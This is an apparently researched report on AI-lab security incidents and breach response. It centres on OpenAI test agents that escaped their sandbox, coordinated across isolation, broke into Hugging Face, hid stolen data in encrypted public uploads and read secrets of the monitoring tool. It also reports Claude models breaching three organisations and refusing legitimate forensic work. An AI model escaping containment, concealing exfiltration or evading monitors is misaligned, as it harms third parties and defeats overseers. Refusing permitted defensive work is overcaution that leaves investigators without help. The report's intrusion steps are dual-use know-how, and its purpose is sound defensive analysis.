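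Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not disclosing all of its testing and of overstating the national security implications. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Cathedral could settle much of this dispute with a complete list of what its agents did and when. Without it, Anthropic can't tell what share of the agents' actions it noticed. A company that hires testers should make a complete, timestamped record of their actions a condition of payment.

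Both companies have an interest in how people see the test, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Washington Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

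The test provides little evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights, because the researchers never reached them. It gives other companies a reason to include business software in staged intrusions. A Slack message or meeting transcript may contain a password for the AI backend, and the alerts described above would not cover the systems that store it.

### What dwell times leave out

Mandiant's survey provides a rough benchmark for these tests. Kutscher reports that Mandiant's clients found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024. But the median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14 over the same period.

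These trends are compatible because some intruders became much harder to find. Mandiant says they often settle in edge devices, such as routers and remote-access equipment, which usually lack standard monitoring. Intrusions using the BRICKSTORM backdoor lasted nearly 400 days. The 122-day median for espionage also applies to North Korean IT workers who take jobs at companies under false identities. Defenders can't identify these workers by finding a shell or stolen key, because the company issued their logins.

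Discovery has still become much faster. Fixed Intel gives a median time to discovery of 146 days for 2015 and ten days for 2023. Ransomware may explain part of that improvement, since its operators announce themselves to get paid. In 2025, victims who found the intruder themselves took a median of nine days, compared with 25 days for those who heard from someone outside.

These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the live systems of three organisations, in intrusions dating back to April, and that two of the three had not noticed. Anthropic found the intrusions only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and announced them at the end of July. Three organisations are too few to estimate a rate, but without Anthropic's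 review, two of these intrusions might never have appeared in any survey.

Known cases therefore over-represent noisy intruders, who slow down machines or run up bills. Two of the three intrusions Microsoft described involved cryptocurrency mining.

The bias can be large. Suppose that 70 of every 100 intrusions involve mining and 30 are quiet data thefts, and that victims discover 90% of the mining cases and 20% of the thefts. They would discover 63 mining cases and six thefts, so data theft would make up about 9% of known cases even though it accounts for 30% of all intrusions.

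A company that writes its rules from published cases will probably become good at finding cryptocurrency miners, so it should also include at least one quiet data theft in every staged intrusion. The tester logs in with a valid account from its usual machine, starts no new programs, and copies a small part of a data store that the account reads every day. Most of the rules in this section would miss that, so the test shows how much the company still depends on limiting what each account can read.

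## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, from entry to reconstruction

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Both companies later published detailed accounts of the intrusion.

The test, ExploitGym, asks a model to find and exploit software flaws. Hatagale notes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that it comes from academics at Berkeley. OpenAI says in its technical report that it switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which did most of what followed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and the agents went looking for answers elsewhere. On 8 July, some of them escaped the test environment and reached the public internet.

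The agents reasoned that Hugging Face might host the solutions. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. Cotra was one of three outside investigators who studied the agents' behaviour.

### From one dataset to several clusters

The agents worked on an outside machine, through a code-testing program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone. On 10 July, they found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. With an account, they could upload their own datasets.

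Hugging Face runs workers, programs that open uploaded datasets and return their contents. The agents first tried to make a worker fetch an internal cloud address, but a filter rejected every address outside Hugging Face's own site. The filter didn't check references to local files. Early on Saturday 11 July, the agents uploaded a dataset that named the worker's own files as its data. The worker opened them and returned its environment variables, including secrets, as rows of the dataset. No code from the agents had run yet.

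That took another eleven and a half hours. A second flaw made the worker evaluate a template hidden in a dataset's configuration, much as SGLang evaluated chat templates, and the agents used the flaw to run commands.

The agents gained the rest of their access mostly through excessive permissions. Containers could reach the cloud's metadata service, which gives a machine its credentials, so the agents could pose as the machine. A storage program's role allowed them to create a privileged container, one with access to the whole machine. They then read a stored secret that held 136 keys. One belonged to the service that staff use to reach Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face had mistakenly used the same credential for several clusters and given it full administrator rights.

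The table combines times from OpenAI's report with those in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A worker returns its own secrets |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Agents share the stolen credentials with one another |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a worker |
| 11 July, 19:53 | Agents create a privileged container and control the machine under it |
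| 11 July, 22:43 | The shared credential gives them administrator rights on several clusters |
| 12 July, 17:28 | A 731 MB private test file reaches OpenAI's test environment |
| 12 July, 22:59 | Agents join Hugging Face's private network from the outside machine |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents copy private source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cut off network access |

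By the end, the agents had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also held credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, databases and messaging system. Hatagale reports that they had full administrator rights on two clusters, while OpenAI confirms such rights on one and a privileged container in another.

Some controls held, according to an analysis of Hugging Face's timeline by Anzenna, a security company. The cloud account blocked every attempt to change anything. The main database accepted connections only from approved addresses, and two attempts to reach it timed out. But a second, internal database had a fixed password, which the agents read from the worker's environment.

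### Signals that woke nobody

Hugging Face's tools detected the attack. According to Anzenna, live monitoring of running programs and the system that collects security records both produced signals, each ambiguous on its own. An AI system combined them into what Hugging Face called "a coherent attack signal". But it didn't raise the alert's severity, so nobody on call got a message, and Hugging Face lost time. The company hasn't said when the signals were combined, so outsiders can't tell how much time it lost.

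This seems at odds with Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. In it, the company credited its AI tools with the discovery and wrote that "it was the correlation of those signals that flagged the compromise". Both accounts can be true, because correlating the signals exposed the intrusion but the result was rated too low in severity to bring anyone in quickly.

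The IT company noze reads the timeline differently, concluding that Hugging Face did not connect the signals while the attack was under way. If so, Hugging Face needed better analysis, whereas on Anzenna's reading it needed a better rule for waking people. Hugging Face now gets high-severity signals to a responder within minutes, "any day of the week", which fits Anzenna's reading better. That wording suggests that weekend cover had been weak, and most of the intrusion took place on a Saturday and Sunday.

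The amount of activity also made the attack harder to interpret. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, shows 17,613 recovered actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). The first 4,914 took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face, so its defences could have detected at most 12,699, which is still about 220 an hour for two and a half days. According to a post-mortem reviewed by Hugging Face's team and summarised by the security training organisation SANS, the early probes individually fell below the threshold for escalation.

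Anzenna suggests watching for a few events that should almost never happen, however much other activity there is. Examples are the creation of a privileged container, a machine's credentials turning up at an outside address, and 181 enrolments in the private network with a single key. The privileged container was created two hours and 50 minutes before the agents became administrators of several clusters. A responder who got that alert and acted within two hours could have prevented the most damaging step. An alert for a worker reading its own stored secrets might have come 15 hours before that one, but only if Hugging Face's monitoring recorded file reads as well as new programs.

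The intrusion is weak evidence of how Hugging Face would fare against a quiet thief. Each of the agents' short-lived test environments started from nothing, so they kept rebuilding their tools and repeating searches. A person who already knew the route would need far fewer steps. Hatagale counts only 56 actions that sent data out, about 0.3% of the total. If a patient intruder needed 300 actions and spread them over 30 days, that would be ten a day, too few for any alert based on volume to pick out. The alert for a privileged container would still work, because it needs only one event.

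For the same reason, the discovery within two and a half days is weak evidence of how long intruders usually go undetected at Hugging Face. It is much shorter than the 14-day median in Mandiant's survey, but few of the intruders in that survey would have made 220 attempts an hour.

### OpenAI's alerts before and after

On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, an OpenAI monitoring tool warned that something inside the research environment was scanning for open ports. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were posting messages to each other on an internal package server, which supplies software to the test machines. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

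Late on 4 July, the agents' activity made that server unavailable, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised account and unauthorised program extensions, and concluded that someone had administrator control of the server. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a replacement running by early the next day. These were sound steps for a compromised server, but OpenAI's incident response leaders did not understand what the message board meant, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

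People noticed this breach but did not fully act on it. OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The only outsiders who have checked this part of the story are advisers OpenAI hired, including the security company CrowdStrike. The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI. They looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit.

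OpenAI didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model had carried it out. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

The alert that led to the answer came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. It flagged unusual calls from accounts linked to the package server. By 14:43, agents had stolen more credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including some for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI had detected the attack, but responders didn't begin stopping the test runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

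On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials as part of its response to the attack, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, ten days after the agents first got in.

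### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its best evidence came from the intruding agents' own logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that staff recovered some of these logs from the outside machine while fighting off the attack. They matched the logs with records from the dataset workers and the public interface through which users fetch data.

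The agents' logs showed what they had tried, and Hugging Face's matching records helped to show what had happened as a result. But Hugging Face recovered only some of the agents' logs, so 17,600 is a minimum. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face also had to correct its account of the duration. The recovered campaign lasted four and a half days, but only the last two and a half were inside Hugging Face's systems. An investigator who used the longer figure would search the wrong logs for the first two days.

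Much of the material was unreadable at first because the agents had cut their data into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with a key. They had then passed it through ordinary public services that staff would have had little reason to distrust, including datasets on Hugging Face itself. According to noze, a simple text search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets, and investigators found the rest after reversing the scrambling. If a company had replaced only the credentials from the first search, the intruder would still have had the other three quarters.

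Hugging Face used AI models for this work because 17,600 actions were too many to read by hand. It began with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the task because their safeguards did not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says that the analysis took hours instead of days and that no stolen credentials had to leave its systems.

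SANS and Hugging Face both advise defenders to test such a model before they need one. A prior agreement with a hosted provider might avoid the refusals, but defenders would still have to send live credentials to another company during a breach.

The evidence also contained false leads. The agents had left long passages of their own reasoning and pieces of test code that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because staff could not tell the test code from real rootkits. Rebuilding was probably quicker than proving each file harmless, and safer because staff might have misjudged one.

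Few victims will have evidence this good, because an ordinary thief doesn't leave readable logs on a machine the victim can reach or publish a report afterwards. A company planning its own investigation should assume it will have only its own logs.

### What the agents took

Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests. One version of its summary, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, says the datasets held challenge solutions. Another, given by Schneier, says their names and files "suggest a connection" to the challenges. The weaker wording means Hugging Face judged the contents partly by the datasets' names. The only other customer records the agents read were operational details of searches on the dataset server.

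Dubach warns that the count of five datasets covers only customer content, not the full extent of the intrusion. The agents also took source code and a large number of internal credentials. Hugging Face mentioned only "several credentials" in its first statement, when it was still assessing the damage.

According to noze, network flow logs rule out bulk extraction, and the internal database was read but never changed. The logs are good evidence that the database was not copied in full, since that would have produced a large and unusual transfer.

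They are weaker evidence about everything else. The agents often sent results out through Hugging Face's own public datasets, where the traffic would look like ordinary uploads and downloads. In one case they encrypted a 16 MB private archive, split it into five parts and posted the parts publicly. Investigators can find such thefts only by examining the datasets themselves, which Hugging Face could do because it hosts them.

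OpenAI's list of events also includes "large-scale exfiltration" of encrypted data and the full history of one code repository from Hugging Face's cloud storage early on 13 July. So the finding about bulk copying should be read as applying to the database and customers' data, not the company's internal files.

Hugging Face also had to rule out tampering, because the agents had gained permission to change its source code. It checked the hashes of its published packages and container images, and they matched the expected values. According to noze, a review found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working copies of the code). But OpenAI says agents modified a private repository and proposed a change, and that the branch was later deleted without reaching any release. Both statements could be accurate if the review counted only the changes and branches that remained. A company in this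 position should also check the audit log for deleted branches.

### Remedies on both sides

Hugging Face closed both flaws in its dataset processing, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on which containers its clusters will start. It also blocked containers from reaching the metadata service. That last change would probably have slowed the agents most, because their first step beyond the worker depended on the machine's credentials. The company also gave users general advice to replace their access tokens, although it had found no evidence of changes to public models or datasets.

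On 19 July, agents at OpenAI running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server's storage. They used it to make themselves administrators. The earlier agents' administrator access had ended, but anyone who found their files could restore it.

OpenAI now runs high-risk tests in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network restrictions, and it is adding decoys. It has also expanded automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That seems plausible, though OpenAI judged this after learning what to look for. Only the company running the agents can use this method. Hugging Face could not have read the agents' reasoning during the attack, and there would be no written reasoning to monitor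 if the intruder were human.

The most useful change for other companies is OpenAI's rule that responders are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. On 27 June, responders had already confirmed that the port scan was real, so under this rule they would have paused the test. The rule will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but a test run can start again the next day.

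## Working out what was taken and whom to tell

When an alert or a stranger's email suggests a breach, some natural reactions, such as restarting a server or deleting an account, destroy the evidence of what happened.

Suppose that on Friday 30 October an analyst at the example deployment notices logins to a researcher's account from an address the researcher doesn't recognise. The company hasn't yet introduced temporary approvals, so the account can read the prompt log, the fine-tuning data and the weights.

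### The order of an investigation

1. Pause automatic deletion of logs and backups, and stop automatic scaling from shutting servers down.
2. Cut affected machines off from the network but leave them running, then copy their memory and disks.
3. Copy the logs to storage that the suspect accounts can't change.
4. Disable any stolen credential that can delete logs or backups, then all the other stolen ones at once.
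5. Trace the intruder back to the earliest sign of entry.
6. List everything that each stolen credential could open.
7. Use the records to shorten that list.

The company should copy a program's memory before replacing its keys, because the program usually has to restart to load a new key, and restarting wipes its memory. Disabling a login does much less damage to the evidence, and a thief needs only 19 minutes to copy the example deployment's model, so the company should disable the researcher's login immediately, even if that warns the intruder. It should also cancel the login's active sessions, since tokens issued earlier may still work after a password change. Staff should discuss all this by phone or through outside accounts, because the intruder may be reading the internal chat.

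Disabling stolen credentials one at a time is risky because an intruder who loses one may switch to another and start deleting things. Staff should disable accounts rather than delete them, because deletion may remove the record of what an account could open.

To find the earliest sign of entry, the team searches the logs for the unfamiliar address, then for any other accounts that used it, then for other addresses those accounts used. The team repeats these steps until a round finds nothing earlier. Short retention periods can mislead investigators, because the intruder may have entered before the logs begin. At the example deployment, login records go back three years and show the first strange login on 1 September, so the intruder had access for 60 days.

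The list of what the login could open should use the permissions of that period, not today's. It also has to include any credentials stored in those places, and whatever those credentials could open in turn. This example assumes there were no stored credentials, so the intruder could have read the 140 GB model, the 400 GB of fine-tuning data and 90 days of conversations (the 30 days already stored on 1 September and the 60 that followed), a total of 1,620 GB.

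The storage and server logs cover all 60 days of the intrusion and show that the stolen login never opened any copy of the weights. The database's query log shows that the login retrieved the text of 12,000 requests, about 72 MB. The company turned on read logging for the fine-tuning data only on 1 October, halfway through the intrusion. That log shows no reads by the stolen login after that date.

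### What "no evidence of access" can mean

The company could truthfully write "we have no evidence of access" about both the weights and the fine-tuning data, although it knows far more about the weights. The statement would also be true of a store with no logs. The table gives more exact wording for each case.

| Records | Wording they justify |
|---|---|
| Complete: they cover every way of reading the store for the whole intrusion, and the intruder couldn't edit them | "Our records cover the whole intrusion and show that the intruder did not read this data." |
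| Partial: they miss some of the period or some ways of reading the store | "Our records for these dates show no access. We can't rule out access on the other dates." |
| None | "We don't know whether the intruder read this data, and we are treating it as copied." |

The fine-tuning data falls into the partial grade. An accurate notice would say that the logs show no access with the stolen login from 1 to 30 October, and that the company has no log of reads for September and is treating the data as copied.

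The clean log for October covers only half the period, so it doesn't rule out theft. The intruder also had 30 unlogged days, and copying the whole bucket takes 53 minutes at one gigabit per second. Suppose investigators first thought there was a 50% chance that the intruder had copied the bucket once, on a random day. The clean log lowers that to 33%. But thieves often copy data soon after they arrive, and if 90% of copying happens in the first half of an intrusion, which was unlogged here, the chance falls only to 47%.

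Cloud usage reports may help more, since some give the amount of data that left each bucket. If the September report shows 2 GB leaving this bucket for the internet, nobody downloaded all 400 GB directly. But 2 GB could still hold 500,000 training examples of 4 KB each. The intruder could also have moved the data to other machines at the same provider first, so the team has to check the traffic leaving those machines too.

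Dubach calls Hugging Face's statements about its own intrusion "bounded findings", because the absence of bulk extraction in the logs the company reviewed doesn't show that no data left. He labels each claim as confirmed, assessed (a named source's interpretation of stated evidence), unknown or corrected, and covers access, modification and publication in separate sentences. This seems a good model for a breach notice. A customer learns more from "The intruder could change our code, and we found no changes in any release" than from "our code is safe".

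A record of a blocked request shows only that that particular request failed. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the agents still read a secret that held 136 keys.

### What new keys can't undo

Replacing a stolen key makes the thief's copy useless. Nothing similar works for weights, conversations or training records, so the response is mostly to warn people and limit later harm.

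Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards. They can also search for prompts that make the model misbehave, then use those prompts against the owner's live service. If someone had taken the weights from the example deployment, its owner would have good reason to watch for such prompts and replace the model sooner than planned.

The company should search the 12,000 stolen requests for credentials and warn the users who sent them first, because they can still change their passwords. A warning can't undo the exposure for someone who described an illness, but it can help them prepare for blackmail or a convincing fake email.

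People whose data is in the training records are harder to notify because they may never have used the service. If a hospital supplied the records, for example, only the hospital can contact the patients. Neither deleting the company's copy of the records nor retraining the model without them does anything about the thief's copy.

### Checking data and weights for alteration

An intruder who could write to a store may have changed the files in it. To check, the company computes a hash of each file and compares it with one made before the first sign of entry. The older hashes must come from somewhere the intruder couldn't write, such as the log account, because an intruder who could replace a file could also replace a hash stored beside it. At 2 GB per second, hashing all 900 GB at the example deployment takes seven and a half minutes.

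Checking only a sample would save effort but would probably miss a small number of altered records. The 400 GB of fine-tuning data holds about 100 million records of 4 KB each. If an intruder altered 250 of them, a random sample of 10,000 would have only a 2.5% chance of including any.

If no trustworthy hashes exist, the company can compare the files with a backup made before the intrusion or, for a model it downloaded and never modified, with the publisher's copy. A prompt log changes all day, so its hash won't match the backup's, but the old entries should still be identical. Ordinary jobs will have caused some of the differences. Someone has to match each difference to a job that ran at that time, and restore the older version if no job explains it.

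The team should check the training data before the models. Suppose the intruder altered a dataset on 10 September and the company trained a model on it ten days later. The model would pass its hash check, but the company would have to retrain it or go back to an older version. Asking the suspect model questions is a poor substitute for checking the data, since an intruder can train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase.

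The team also needs to check small files that change what a model does, including chat templates, adapters and system prompts. Every inference server has its own copies, so the check has to include each server as well as the training store.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

A company can learn what an intruder took without telling the public. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The public learned of this from a New York Times report in July 2024. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of that report, relies on two anonymous sources, who said the hacker didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Fortune (2024) repeated the Times's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

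OpenAI's executives told employees about the theft at a meeting in April 2023, about 15 months before the report. According to the two sources, the executives decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't consider the theft a threat to national security, because they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to another country's government. They didn't tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

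Some OpenAI employees feared that China or another adversary could steal the company's technology in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical programmes there, sent the board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to prevent this. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said the company accused him of leaking other information, but that the dismissal was political. OpenAI said it appreciated his concerns but they hadn't led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

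OpenAI's first reason is somewhat persuasive, because knowing about the theft wouldn't have helped customers protect themselves. The second is weaker, because the company was relying on its own judgement of who the hacker was, which the FBI could have tested without a public announcement. Even a hacker with no government ties can sell what they took. Still, if the sources were right about what the hacker reached, the loss was much smaller than a theft of model weights would have been.

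### What the law requires

The table lists the main legal deadlines in the EU, California and New York. A company may have to meet several at once, and also comply with US state laws on personal data and the notice terms in its contracts.

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Whom it binds | Models not yet on the market | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours | Whoever decides how and why to use the data | Covered if personal data is involved | May 2018 |
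| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident, with no exact starting point | "Without undue delay" | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Disputed | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Becoming aware of a serious incident | 15 days, or less in urgent cases | Providers of high-risk systems | Mostly excluded | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Developers of the largest models | Covered | January 2026 |
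| New York, RAISE Act | Determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | The same, for models with a link to New York | Covered | January 2027 |

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is the law most likely to apply to a company like the one in the example deployment, if it handles data about people in Europe. The company has to notify the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Regulators treat a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been affected. If the team reaches that point at 14:00 on Friday 30 October, the 72-hour deadline is 14:00 on Monday, because the weekend counts. The first notice can be incomplete, which suits investigations like the one at Fireworks, whose account of its losses grew over a month. A supplier that only processes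 the data for someone else has to tell its customer without undue delay, and the customer then notifies the authority.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and, as Mondaq explains, to require notice only where a breach is likely to cause a "high risk" to individuals. The EU's data protection authorities support both changes, according to Clifford Chance (2026). But Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the proposal was still in committee in summer 2026, so companies should plan for 72 hours.

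#### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, but it's unclear how serious an incident has to be. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models is more specific. Its signatories promised a first report within five days of learning about a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of weights.

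Whether Article 55 applies to unreleased models is also disputed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that the duty begins only when a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model that carried out most of that attack. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, supports this reading. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", a phrase that does not clearly describe an accidental escape from a test.

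However, recital 115 of the Act, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. A recital only helps to interpret the law, so it probably can't override an explicit exclusion. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The question now matters in practice because the EU is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

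Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit decisions. Freshfields says providers must report to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of a serious incident, and within two days in some urgent cases. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force from 27 July postponed them. According to Leaseurope, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

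The postponement affects log-keeping too. The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the companies that provide or use them to keep those logs for at least six months. Six months would cover the median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's survey, which lasted 122 days, but not those that lasted more than a year. The required logs concern how the system operates, so a company could keep all of them and still have no record of who read its training store or weights. For general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that providers must keep their incident documents for at least five years.

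#### California and New York

SB 53 requires developers to report some thefts of weights. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a thief copies the weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer has no duty to report the theft under this provision. An injury may come much later, when somebody misuses the stolen model, and the developer may never learn of it because the thief runs the model elsewhere.

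The law also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, and prohibits them from making materially false statements about whether they follow those practices. It covers models used only inside the company as well. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests, so customers might still not learn of a reported theft.

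The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same injury condition. The main difference is that the reporting period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. The law covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and then negotiated changes, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

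Both states' laws apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a 70-billion-parameter model like the one in the example deployment would need about 238 trillion tokens to pass that threshold. Even if both laws had existed in 2023, neither would have required OpenAI to report that year's intrusion, because the hacker reportedly did not reach any weights or injure anyone.

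A federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would remove the injury condition. Its July draft counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. Governments and other companies could then act on a report before anybody misuses the model. The change would also produce more reports, including some about accidental access by employees that did no harm. Saxena reported on 17 September in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor.
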